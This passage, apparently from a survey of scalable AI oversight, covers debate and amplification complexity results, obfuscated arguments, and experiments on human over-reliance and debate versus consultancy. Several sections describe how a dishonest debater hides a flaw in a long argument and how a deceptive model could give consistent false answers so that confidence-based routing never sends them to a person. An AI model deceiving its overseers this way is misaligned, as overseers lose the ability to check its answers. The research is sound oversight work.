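Irving and colleagues proved that a suitable fast judge can settle any problem in PSPACE if the debaters play perfectly. In one of their examples, Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and the judge can test only one number at a time. The debaters keep halving the range in dispute, as with the list of 1,024 numbers. If the enormous number has 100 digits, nobody could write out every candidate, but about 330 halvings leave a single number for the judge to test.

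### The classes claimed for each method

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* extended this analysis to the other proposals, and *Weak HCH accesses EXP* strengthened several of the results (Hubinger, 2020). These results involve three larger classes. EXP contains the problems that a program can solve in exponential time, and NEXP contains those whose answers a program can check in exponential time. R contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve at all.

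All the results assume that the judge can solve every problem in P and nothing harder, that the models can be arbitrarily powerful, and that training reaches its optimum. For the methods Hubinger analysed, the judge can also consult the model during training.

| Method | Class | What the judge does | What training has to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | PSPACE | Checks the last claim in dispute | Two debaters who play perfectly |
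| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Also looks for contradictions between a debater and its saved copies | Two debaters who play perfectly |
| Amplification by imitation | EXP | Splits questions by a fixed rule and combines the replies | A model that answers exactly as the assisted person does |
| Approval-based amplification | EXP | Works out an answer with the model's help, then rates the model's answer by how close it is | A model that always gets the highest rating |
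| Recursive reward modelling | EXP | Rates answers in the same way, on tasks with a single action | A perfect reward model, and an agent that gets the highest reward |
| Market making | EXP | Accepts only a few kinds of argument, which may cite the market maker's other predictions | Predictions that no permitted argument can move |
| Amplification by imitation, with pointers | R | Also handles references to texts too long to read | A model that answers exactly as the assisted person does |
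| Market making, with pointers | R | Also handles references to texts too long to read | Predictions that no permitted argument can move |

The proof for amplification uses a Turing machine, a simplified computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one cell at a time. To work out what the machine is doing at step one trillion, for example, H asks the model what state the machine was in one step earlier, and which symbols were under its head and on either side. H then applies one rule from the machine's instructions. The model's answer about the earlier step depends on the step before that, and so on back to step 0, which H knows.

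The machine can run for an exponential number of steps because H only has to write down the number of a step, and "one trillion" takes 13 digits. With pointers, H can refer to a stored text of any length and read only a small part of it. Step numbers then no longer have to be short, so the method covers any computation that eventually stops.

The table is a poor guide to which method is best. Hubinger first placed amplification and recursive reward modelling at PSPACE, below market making, then found that his proof for market making also worked for them. The results are also only lower bounds, so a better proof could move a method up again. In the proofs for approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling, H works out an answer and rewards the model for matching it. This turns both methods into imitation and leaves out the main reason for using them, that people may be able to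 judge work they could not produce.

Methods can also differ in ways that the classes don't capture. Irving and colleagues consider a judge who can compare any two holiday destinations. A debate needs only two turns, in which Alice names a destination and Bob names a better one if there is one. Amplification has to narrow the options through a tree of comparisons, which takes ten levels for 1,000 destinations. Debate takes fewer steps because a debater can find the comparison that matters, even when no person would have thought of it. Irving and colleagues note that amplification could gain the same advantage by training the model that asks the subquestions to expose errors in the answers.

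### Perfect players and real ones

These results show what the judge should believe if the models are optimal, but they do not give the judge a way to confirm any particular answer. Hubinger notes that debate reaches NP rather than PSPACE if we count only the questions whose answers the judge can verify without assuming perfect play.

A commenter on Hubinger's first post argued that this undermines the case for safety. A model at the optimum would have to solve problems outside P at scale, which physical machines presumably can't do. Nobody can therefore build the optimal model, and arguments about how it behaves don't establish that a real one is safe. Hubinger accepted that such arguments don't necessarily carry over to real models, and said researchers would need guarantees that also hold away from the optimum. He described his proofs as something like analogies that help show how powerful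 the proposals are in theory.

The judge is also idealised, because complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with size, whereas a person has a fixed amount of time and attention. Another commenter pointed out that people can solve small puzzles in NP but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P. The same commenter found the debate proof more convincing than the others, because it works by narrowing down a disagreement, as debate is supposed to do in practice. The amplification proof relies on simulating a Turing machine, which nobody expects a person to do when using amplification.

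### When HCH agrees with itself

The proof for amplification also depends on every question leading to an earlier step. Without that order, HCH can settle on a false answer. In Shah's example, where the helpers keep turning 100 + 100 into 2 × 100 and back again, the answers have to satisfy only two conditions:

answer to "100 + 100" = answer to "2 × 100"

answer to "2 × 100" = answer to "100 + 100"

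The correct answer, 200, satisfies both, but so does any other number, such as 150. A model that answers 150 to both questions matches the assisted person, because the assisted person gets 150 from the model and repeats it. Its training loss is as low as it can be, so reaching the optimum doesn't guarantee a correct answer in this case.

This cannot happen with Turing machines, because the step number falls by one each time. Questions such as whether a tram line will be busy and whether builders will put up homes beside it have no such number.

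### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An argument that isn't circular can still defeat these methods. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics questions, with human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step contained the error.

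They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that is known not to be prime but that nobody has managed to factor. The honest debater says that it has smaller prime factors, and supports this with a reliable test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.
3. Therefore it has no smaller prime factors.

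One of the first two claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors. The dishonest debater can likewise insist that the honest proof contains a mistake somewhere. In this case, a judge might learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes and reject the dishonest argument for that reason. Barnes and Christiano could not find such a difference between honest and dishonest arguments for the physics questions.

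A debater can make an obfuscated argument without knowing where the error is. The debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right, and about equally likely to be true or false if their answer is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and that it supports their answer, then defend it with another claim chosen the same way. After many repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer is probably relying on several substantial falsehoods, each of which sounds like something an honest debater would say.

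Random checking helps only with some arguments. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. If an argument fails only when at least a tenth of its steps are wrong, 20 checks would find an error in a failed argument about 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

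The problem also affects amplification, since a person who combines hundreds of plausible replies can't tell which one is false. It would affect market making too, because a trader who can't find the flaw can't use it to move the prediction. Careful checking might catch the mistakes that cause error accumulation, discussed earlier, but here the models themselves don't know where to look for the flaw.

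Barnes and Christiano extended debate to NEXP by adding cross-examination, but that result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. They say that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class much like NP except that the checker may use random numbers. In theory, debate then gives the judge little more than ordinary feedback on a written proof does.

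### Debate between models with limited power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives conditions under which limited debaters are enough. The task is a long procedure in which some steps need human judgement, such as reviewing a contract sentence by sentence. The theory treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions but has no known formula. Both debaters have learned to predict people's answers, and the judge can ask a real person.

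An honest debater can carry out the same procedure as its opponent, find a step where their records differ, and point the judge to it. For a procedure of T steps, this takes on the order of T × log T steps, even if a dishonest opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant, so a thousand-page contract needs no more of them than a ten-page one. Once the model is deployed, nobody has to judge the debates, and users accept one model's answer unless the other points out a flaw.

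Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover human judgements that vary at random. The 2018 protocol handled randomness poorly because a dishonest debater could choose the outcomes of random events in a simulation so that each step looked plausible but the final result was extremely unlikely.

Their main condition is that the models can write out reasoning that people could check in full, given enough time and care. This excludes many of the cases that worried Barnes and Christiano, in which an expert knows the answer from experience but has no step-by-step argument that a layperson could follow.

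*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, deals with obfuscated arguments more directly. In an ordinary debate about a program, the critic has to point to a suspicious function, then to a step in that function, and so on until the judge can check something simple, such as which version of a library is in use. A critic that can detect that the program fails but can't locate the fault would lose. In the new protocol, one model, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only has to give each subclaim a probability. The prover then challenges one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

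With RSA-2048, the estimator could assign a probability of about 50% to each of the claims about factors below and above X. It doesn't have to identify which claim is false, and the prover would need to know something about the factors to show that either estimate is wrong. At 50% each, the subclaims are too doubtful to support the conclusion.

The guarantee requires stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the verdict on the main claim. If an argument is stable, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. A true claim may still lose if the only known argument for it has a thousand steps that all have to be right. The protocol therefore rejects some good arguments in order to protect the judge from some bad ones.

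In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how much of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob points to a result that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step and the two values it was based on. For a computation built from s simple logical operations, this takes at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million operations. With a somewhat more general version, the judge can settle every problem that debate can efficiently decide, and the number of bits the judge reads grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

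This result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the error. Debaters with limited power can't find the error in an obfuscated argument. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort. Checking one logical operation takes a moment, but deciding whether one assumption in a passenger forecast is reasonable could take days.

Making a trained model safe would take more than a better protocol. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists three things debate would need in order to reward the right behaviour: a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and guarantees that the model explores enough strategies during training. The sketch also relies on continuing to train the model while it is in use, which it claims is enough only in low-stakes settings.

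### Proofs with one model

Debate needs a second model partly because some tasks depend on human judgement, which is a black box. A 1992 theorem shows that for any task in PSPACE with an exact mathematical definition, a single untrusted model can convince a fast checker of the true answer. The proof uses that definition, so it doesn't work when some steps depend on human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof that no single-model method can work efficiently for every task of this kind. If the result depends on every human answer being right, the checker has to verify all of them.

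Chen and colleagues therefore look for tasks that are less fragile. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. One of their protocols works as follows:

1. The model lists every question it would put to a person, with the answer it expects, and sends a short code that prevents it from changing the list later.
2. It proves that the computation gives the claimed result if those answers are right.
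3. The checker picks 2/ε entries at random and puts those questions to people.

If ε is 10%, people have to answer only 20 questions, whether the list has a thousand entries or a million. When more than 10% of the answers are wrong, the chance that all 20 checks miss them is at most 1/e², or about 14%, and repeating the protocol lowers that chance. The code is secure only against a model with limited computing power, though Chen and colleagues also give slower protocols without this restriction.

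A different protocol needs just one question, but only if a low-degree polynomial can represent the black box. A database can be represented this way, but no such representation is known for human judgement. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards judgements that a simple model could learn.

Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This would remove random mistakes but not a misconception that most people share. The checker also needs a description of the whole computation, so the method does not yet apply to tasks that nobody knows how to do. They list extending it to such tasks as an open problem, along with finding out which realistic tasks are robust.

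In all of these results, human judgement defines the right answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead allows for mistakes by the person. The person questions a single model, checks one detail of its claim at a time, and accepts the claim after enough checks have passed. They reject it if any check fails or the rounds run out.

Suppose that each check exposes a false claim half the time, however the model responds, and that the person always rejects a claim exposed as false but also wrongly rejects a true claim in 2% of checks. If a claim must pass five checks, about 3% of false claims and 90% of true ones are accepted. With ten checks, the figures are 0.1% and 82%. Extra checks therefore catch more false claims but also reject more true ones, and tired reviewers would wrongly reject even more. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc show that several small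 checks can meet targets for both kinds of error when one large check with the same total effort can't, as long as the small checks are sufficiently easier.

The guarantee depends on knowing how often a check would expose a false claim. For a conference timetable, the reviewer can get a minimum rate by picking one of the requirements at random to check. For a thirty-year transport forecast, nobody knows the rate. The researchers ran simulations on difficult exam questions, with a language model in place of the person. Answers that this model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others.

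## What AI help does to human evaluators

All four methods depend at some point on a person's judgement, and the proofs about them mostly assume that this judgement is correct. Experiments show that AI help can raise people's overall accuracy and still make them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept a wrong answer from the AI but would have done better alone. An overseer who only repeats the AI's verdict adds nothing, so the cases where the AI is wrong matter most.

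### Sandwiching

To test an oversight method, researchers need a task that the overseers can't judge alone but other people can. Ajeya Cotra proposed a design for this in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts. When the non-experts think they have succeeded, the experts check the results. If the non-experts were wrong, the researchers improve the method and try again, until it works so consistently that they no longer need the experts.

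In Cotra's example, a language model was trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, along with many outdated findings and bad advice from social media. People with no medical training would have to get only the good medical advice out of it, without asking a doctor or opening a medical book.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version at Anthropic. The non-experts could only chat with the 52-billion-parameter model, and an answer key replaced the experts. One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from school, university and professional subjects. The other gave people five minutes to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

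| Who answered | MMLU | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simplest prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about 10 points higher than the model's best result. They had learned to ask for facts and definitions before asking which answer was right. One participant said this "helped me not get primed into believing false answers". In the reading task, they asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the story.

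The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and five people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group because those two scored 84% and 89% unaided, too high to count as the non-experts the design requires. Participants saw the right answer after every question, which real overseers would not, but they were still overconfident. When the vote on an exam question reached 99% confidence, the highest possible, it was right 81% of the time.

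In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the exam results and found that people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Hard questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a strategy in which people answer the questions they know about and accept the model's answers to the rest. This strategy works only while people know things that the model does not, so it would help less with better models. It also doesn't explain the gains on the reading task.

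Recchia and colleagues then ran a chat experiment with questions that few participants could answer alone, about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, exactly three of which GPT-3.5 had answered correctly when asked directly beforehand. Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by accepting all the model's earlier answers.

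### Evidence and conclusions

An earlier experiment found that written arguments did not help readers. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired experienced writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about 5,000-word stories, with up to three quotations per argument. The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question. On the largest group, about half of the questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with only the story, 73.3% with the story and quotations, and 71.7% with the story, quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

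The arguments may have distracted people or made them suspicious. In a survey, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, some after being misled. Judges were also slightly more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer, and each extra quotation raised its chances by about 4 points.

A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments, gave judges up to five minutes per judgement and let them decline to answer. With the arguments on both sides, judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. With only the quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People wrote the arguments, and the format allowed only one reply. Later experiments in which humans judged longer debates had better results.

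*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from Google DeepMind, separated evidence from argument more carefully. It looked at fact-checking answers by the chatbot Gemini. The team trained an AI rater that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains whether they support each claim and gives a verdict. For the claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, it might quote one page that gives their content as 58.8 mg per 100 g and another that gives the adult requirement as 40 mg a day, then conclude that the claim is accurate.

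The researchers divided people from Prolific, a website that recruits study participants, into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without AI help, and each of the others saw a different part of the AI rater's output. These are the results for three of the groups on the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, and on which it was right 60.5% of the time:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
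|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% can be calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's own accuracy. Adding the reasoning and verdicts therefore helped people most when the AI was right but lowered their accuracy by about 16 points when it was wrong. The quotations alone were the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy.

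People who see only the quotations about strawberries have to compare 58.8 with 40 themselves, and they may notice that a quotation is about a different fruit or comes from an unreliable source. People who also see the word "accurate" and a fluent explanation can skip these checks. The explanation seems to matter as much as the verdict, since a verdict alone did not significantly reduce people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, but a verdict with reasoning or a confidence score did.

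Jain and colleagues point out that the quotations may have been sound even where the final verdict was wrong, which would explain why they did no harm. A deceptive AI could choose its quotations as selectively as the expert in Katja Grace's scheme. This rater had learned to search for evidence on both sides, so the study doesn't show how well people would cope with one-sided quotations. Critiques can also be evidence when they point to a particular line of code or a missing fact that the reader can check.

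### Looking for support after seeing the answer

Evidence may help people less if they already have a conclusion in mind, because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe information that supports what one already thinks. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on the same four subjects. The freelancers first gave their own estimate, then read an answer by GPT-4 and spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. They knew that such answers were right most of the time but not always. The actual share was 75%.

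After this research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. A long answer about surgery, for example, might make nine correct statements about anatomy and then recommend the wrong operation. Someone who looks up a few of the statements will probably find that they are true, and may take this as support for the recommendation even though those checks did not test it.

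Half of the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. One list included a question about the exact meanings of two Lojban words, "klaku" (cry) and "krixa" (scream), and a reader needed only those meanings to choose between two translations. Most lists were less useful, and experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert. People with the lists were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without them.

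A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more. Two scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50.0% and 58.3%. Ten people are too few to prove much, and they were not part of the randomised comparison, but the pattern suggests that seeing GPT-4's answers moved people's scores towards the model's own accuracy of 75%, raising the scores of the weakest researchers and lowering those of the strongest.

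The quotations in the DeepMind study and the web pages in this one were similar evidence, but an important difference is that the freelancers had already read a worked-out answer. The tasks also differed in other ways, so a direct test would give some people the evidence before the AI's verdict and others the same evidence after it.

This creates a problem for any method in which the judge knows or can guess what the model believes. For example, if a company asks people to check whether its newest model is trustworthy, they may expect a yes before they see any evidence. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect, in which the model's reputation influences the judge even if the model makes no argument.

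### Offering several answers

An obvious remedy is to show people more than one possible answer. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the two answers GPT-5-mini ranked as most likely, each with a short explanation. On the questions where the model was least confident, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%.

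Most of the improvement came from accepting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller increase could have been due to chance. People tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct. Psychologists call this anchoring, which means that a judgement stays too close to the first answer or number a person sees.

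Shi and colleagues tried to remove this anchor in the October 2026 study that also tested subtasks. They had Claude Sonnet suggest up to three answers with short justifications, put them in random order and hid the model's confidence. Three raters voted on each item, as with the subtasks, and the whole study had 416 participants.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with the suggestions and 62.5% without. People's accuracy rose by 7.3 points where Sonnet was right but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% where it was wrong, so they missed more than two fifths of the corrections they would have made alone. They also recognised fewer unsafe plans by AI agents, 81.2% with the suggestions compared with 89.7% without.

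In many of these cases, the list on the screen included the right answer. When Sonnet's favourite was wrong but another suggestion was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in a test on detecting lies by AI systems, and 16% of the time in a test on which of two replies a person had preferred. They could not see which answer Sonnet favoured, so its place in the list does not explain their choices. The justification for Sonnet's favourite may have been more convincing, or people may have found that answer plausible for the same reasons Sonnet did.

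The averages combine tasks with very different results. The suggestions raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness but lowered it by 26.3 points on questions that required a web search, which the assistant could not do. Shi and colleagues recruited the people with and without help in separate rounds, so some of the difference between the two groups may also be due to who took part.

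### Sending only some cases to people

Developers can combine the judgments of people and AI without showing either one the other's answer. If people and AI make different mistakes, developers can accept the AI's verdict in some cases and ask people in the rest. Researchers call it complementarity when the combination is more accurate than either alone.

Jain and colleagues chose the cases by the AI rater's confidence. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured how often it reached the same verdict. If no more than 62% of the usable runs agreed, people decided instead. The accuracy of this combination is

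AI's accuracy on all cases + share sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − AI's accuracy on them)

The AI was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. It was unsure about 280 of them, or 14.6%, and on these a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with the AI's 60.5%. The combination therefore scored

87.7% + 14.6% × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 89.3%

When people saw search results and quotations for the sentences sent to them, the combination reached 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since anyone from the earlier experiments could take part again. The researchers also chose the 62% limit using the same sentences they measured the result on, which may make the method look slightly better than it is.

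Helping people with every sentence worked less well. People with AI help did better than unaided people but worse than the AI alone, because the AI was almost always right when it was confident and people could only add mistakes. This agrees with Vaccaro and others' review of 106 earlier experiments, which Recchia and colleagues summarise. In that review, people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better than people, and better than either alone where people were better than the AI. Sending only some cases to people is better when developers can identify the cases where people have the advantage.

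Those cases are often hard to find. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Choosing between them by confidence gave 69.3%, but the study was much too small to confirm the 0.4-point improvement. Unaided people were less accurate than the model even on the answers it was least confident about. On three tests of spotting deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

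Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which people and AI were closer. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of items, and unaided people were right on another 12.7%. A perfect method of choosing would therefore score

65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

Across 260 combinations of test, confidence measure and human group, the best rule for choosing between the two sources scored on average 0.3 points below the better source alone. However, people had more to add than a second AI did. On the items kept for testing, a perfect choice between Sonnet and Gemini would have been right 74.9% of the time, compared with at least 78.1% for a perfect choice between people and either model.

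Sorting by confidence also has a safety weakness, because cases where the AI is confident but wrong never reach a person. A model that deliberately deceived its overseers might give the same false answer every time, which the method would count as high confidence. Developers could also send people a random sample of confident answers, which would show how often such errors occur but catch only some of them.

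### Attempts to reduce over-reliance

Withholding the AI's verdict has the best measured effect so far. In the DeepMind study, showing evaluators the AI's reasoning and verdicts led to a gain of about 15 points on sentences the AI got right and a loss of about 16 points on sentences it got wrong. Withholding the verdicts removed the loss and kept 8 points of the gain.

Reading arguments for both answers also made people trust the model less. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants read an argument for each answer before they chatted with the model. The chat then multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 3 on average, compared with about 5 for the other participants. Those who read the arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. Overall, they were right 73% of the time,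 compared with 69% for the other participants, and the planned tests showed no significant benefit.

Jain and colleagues tried something similar, showing people two full outputs of the AI rater with opposite verdicts. This prevented over-reliance, but even when the AI was right, people were no more accurate than without help. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%. The two outputs together were twice as long as any other kind of help, and people may have ignored them. The AI also had not been trained to argue for both sides.

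Warnings and bonuses did less to reduce over-reliance. The DeepMind raters over-relied on the AI despite several notices that its output could be misleading. Some of them could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. The bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1% among raters without AI help, but it did not reduce over-reliance among those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, some participants earned an extra $15 for most correct answers, and they too became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

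Another suggestion is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Both experiments by Recchia and colleagues did this, and people still moved towards wrong answers. Committing first may have helped somewhat, but neither experiment had a comparison group that skipped this step. It may also work better on tasks where people know enough to defend their first judgement, since these participants' first judgements were little better than chance.

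Practice changed which kinds of help were useful to the DeepMind raters. After they had done more of these tasks, their unaided accuracy on all sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. In a new round of tests on the sentences the AI was least confident about, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with confidence scores lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Developers would therefore have to keep testing their assistants as raters and models improve. These tests require questions with known answers, which Jain and colleagues expect to become harder to collect as AI approaches or surpasses the experts who supply them.

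## Head-to-head comparisons of oversight methods

Researchers compare oversight methods by giving the same kind of judge the same questions under each method and seeing which helps the judge most. Nearly all of these experiments compare debate with consultancy. The four proposals rarely appear in them, and no known experiment has compared iterated amplification or recursive reward modelling with debate.

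### How a comparison works

In a typical comparison, a weaker judge chooses between two answers with help from a stronger expert. The judge and the expert can each be a person or a language model. To give the expert an advantage, researchers either hide information from the judge, usually a long story that only the expert can read and quote from, or show the judge everything and use a more capable model as the expert.

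Hiding the text from judges makes the experiment well controlled, because they can rarely guess the answer to a question about a story they have never seen. But it poorly imitates the real problem, in which a person may see everything and still not understand it.

Researchers also need reference points. The lowest is usually the judge's accuracy without help, and the highest is the accuracy of someone with the expert's information, such as a judge who reads the whole story. Consultancy is a baseline between the two because it can give the judge as much to read as a debate, but without an opponent.

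Most of these experiments instruct models to argue for an answer but do not train them on the judge's verdicts. They measure how much a judge learns from an exchange, which may differ from what a model would learn if it were rewarded for winning.

### Three measures

The simplest measure is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge ends up with the right answer. It is hard to compare between experiments, because some sets of questions are easier than others. Another measure corrects for this by calculating how much of the gap between judge and expert a method closes:

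(accuracy with the method − accuracy alone) / (expert accuracy − accuracy alone)

If a judge scores 60% alone and an expert scores 95%, a method that raises the judge to 80% closes 20/35, or 57%, of the gap. Within one experiment, the share of the gap closed always ranks methods in the same order as accuracy does.

Neither measure shows whether a method gives the expert a reason to be honest. For that purpose, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose the agent score difference. The model argues for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in another. Let p_T be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer when the model argues for it, and p_F the probability that the judge gives to the false answer when the model argues for that. The measure is

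log(p_T) − log(p_F)

If the judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is 0.29. A model whose goal is to convince the judge then does better by telling the truth. If the difference were zero, lying would work equally well.

This measure can rank two methods differently than accuracy does. Suppose a model chooses the right answer to 90% of questions when it is free to choose. Under the first method, trust, the judge believes whatever the model says. Under the second, debate, two copies of the model debate each other, and the judge picks the true side 80% of the time and always gives the side it picks a probability of 0.9. The judge alone would score 60% and an expert 95%.

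In the debates, an honest model scores an average of 0.8 × log(0.9) + 0.2 × log(0.1) = −0.545, while a dishonest one averages 0.2 × log(0.9) + 0.8 × log(0.1) = −1.863.

| Method | Judge accuracy | Share of the gap closed | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 90% | 86% | 0 |
| Debate | 80% | 57% | 1.32 |

Trusting the model is more accurate only because the model happens to be right so often. If the model started to lie, the judge would believe the lies. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give a similar example and point out that it is close to reality, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer on more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems. If accuracy were the only measure, having no oversight might score best on those problems.

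### Debates about hidden stories

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the human experts were mostly university students with experience of competitive debating. They had read science-fiction stories of about 6,300 tokens that the judges had not read. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the system verified as genuine. Judges could end the session at any time and lost a few points for every extra round. The team collected 413 sessions, some with people as experts and some with GPT-4.

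*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used the same kind of story but did more to make the AI experts persuasive. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Each exchange had three rounds and a 900-word limit, whether it involved one expert or two.

The table gives judge accuracy in both studies. Judges in the earlier study started out close to 50% confident, so the table uses 50% as their unaided accuracy.

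| Judges and experts | Alone | Consultancy | Debate | With the full text | Gap closed by consultancy | Gap closed by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people | 50% | 74% | 84% | 92.5% | 56% | 80% |
| People judging GPT-4 | 50% | 80% | 78% | 92.5% | 71% | 66% |
| People judging GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% | 62% | 97% |
| A language model judging GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% | 13% | 63% |

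The 97% overstates how much of the gap debate closed. The 89% comes from an earlier group of readers, and Khan and colleagues expect experts to do better on their questions, because they kept only questions that every earlier reader had answered correctly. If experts scored 100%, debate would have closed 70% of the gap and consultancy 45%.

GPT-4 was the exception in the earlier study because it was bad at lying. Human consultants who argued for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 argued for a wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, more often than when it argued for the right one (74%). It also quoted little and repeated itself, and 35% of the quoted material in its debates had already appeared. The comparison between the human experts is also weakened by timing, because Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy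 only in June, and the participants changed in the meantime.

The judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helps. In 52% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the crucial evidence out of a dishonest human consultant. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence. The most common fault in the human debates that judges got wrong was the honest debater's poor use of the evidence (46%). Debate might therefore improve with more skilful debaters, whereas more skilful consultants would make consultancy worse.

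Khan and colleagues tested this prediction by varying which model argued and how many drafts it could choose from. The language model judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This is the best evidence in either study for using debate in training, since training on a judge's approval would also make models more persuasive. However, the judge could rely on verified quotations throughout, and Khan and colleagues note that without them a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

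Judges often already have opinions about real-world questions, unlike questions about a story they haven't read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a test on claims about COVID-19, with judges who accepted the scientific consensus and judges who doubted it. Across 448 debates and 448 consultancies, both groups were more accurate after debate. The benefits were largest for judges with mainstream views. When these judges were wrong both before and after the exchange, consultancy raised their confidence about twice as much as debate did (20.0% against 9.9%). Sceptical judges changed their beliefs in much the same way under both methods.

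### When nothing is hidden

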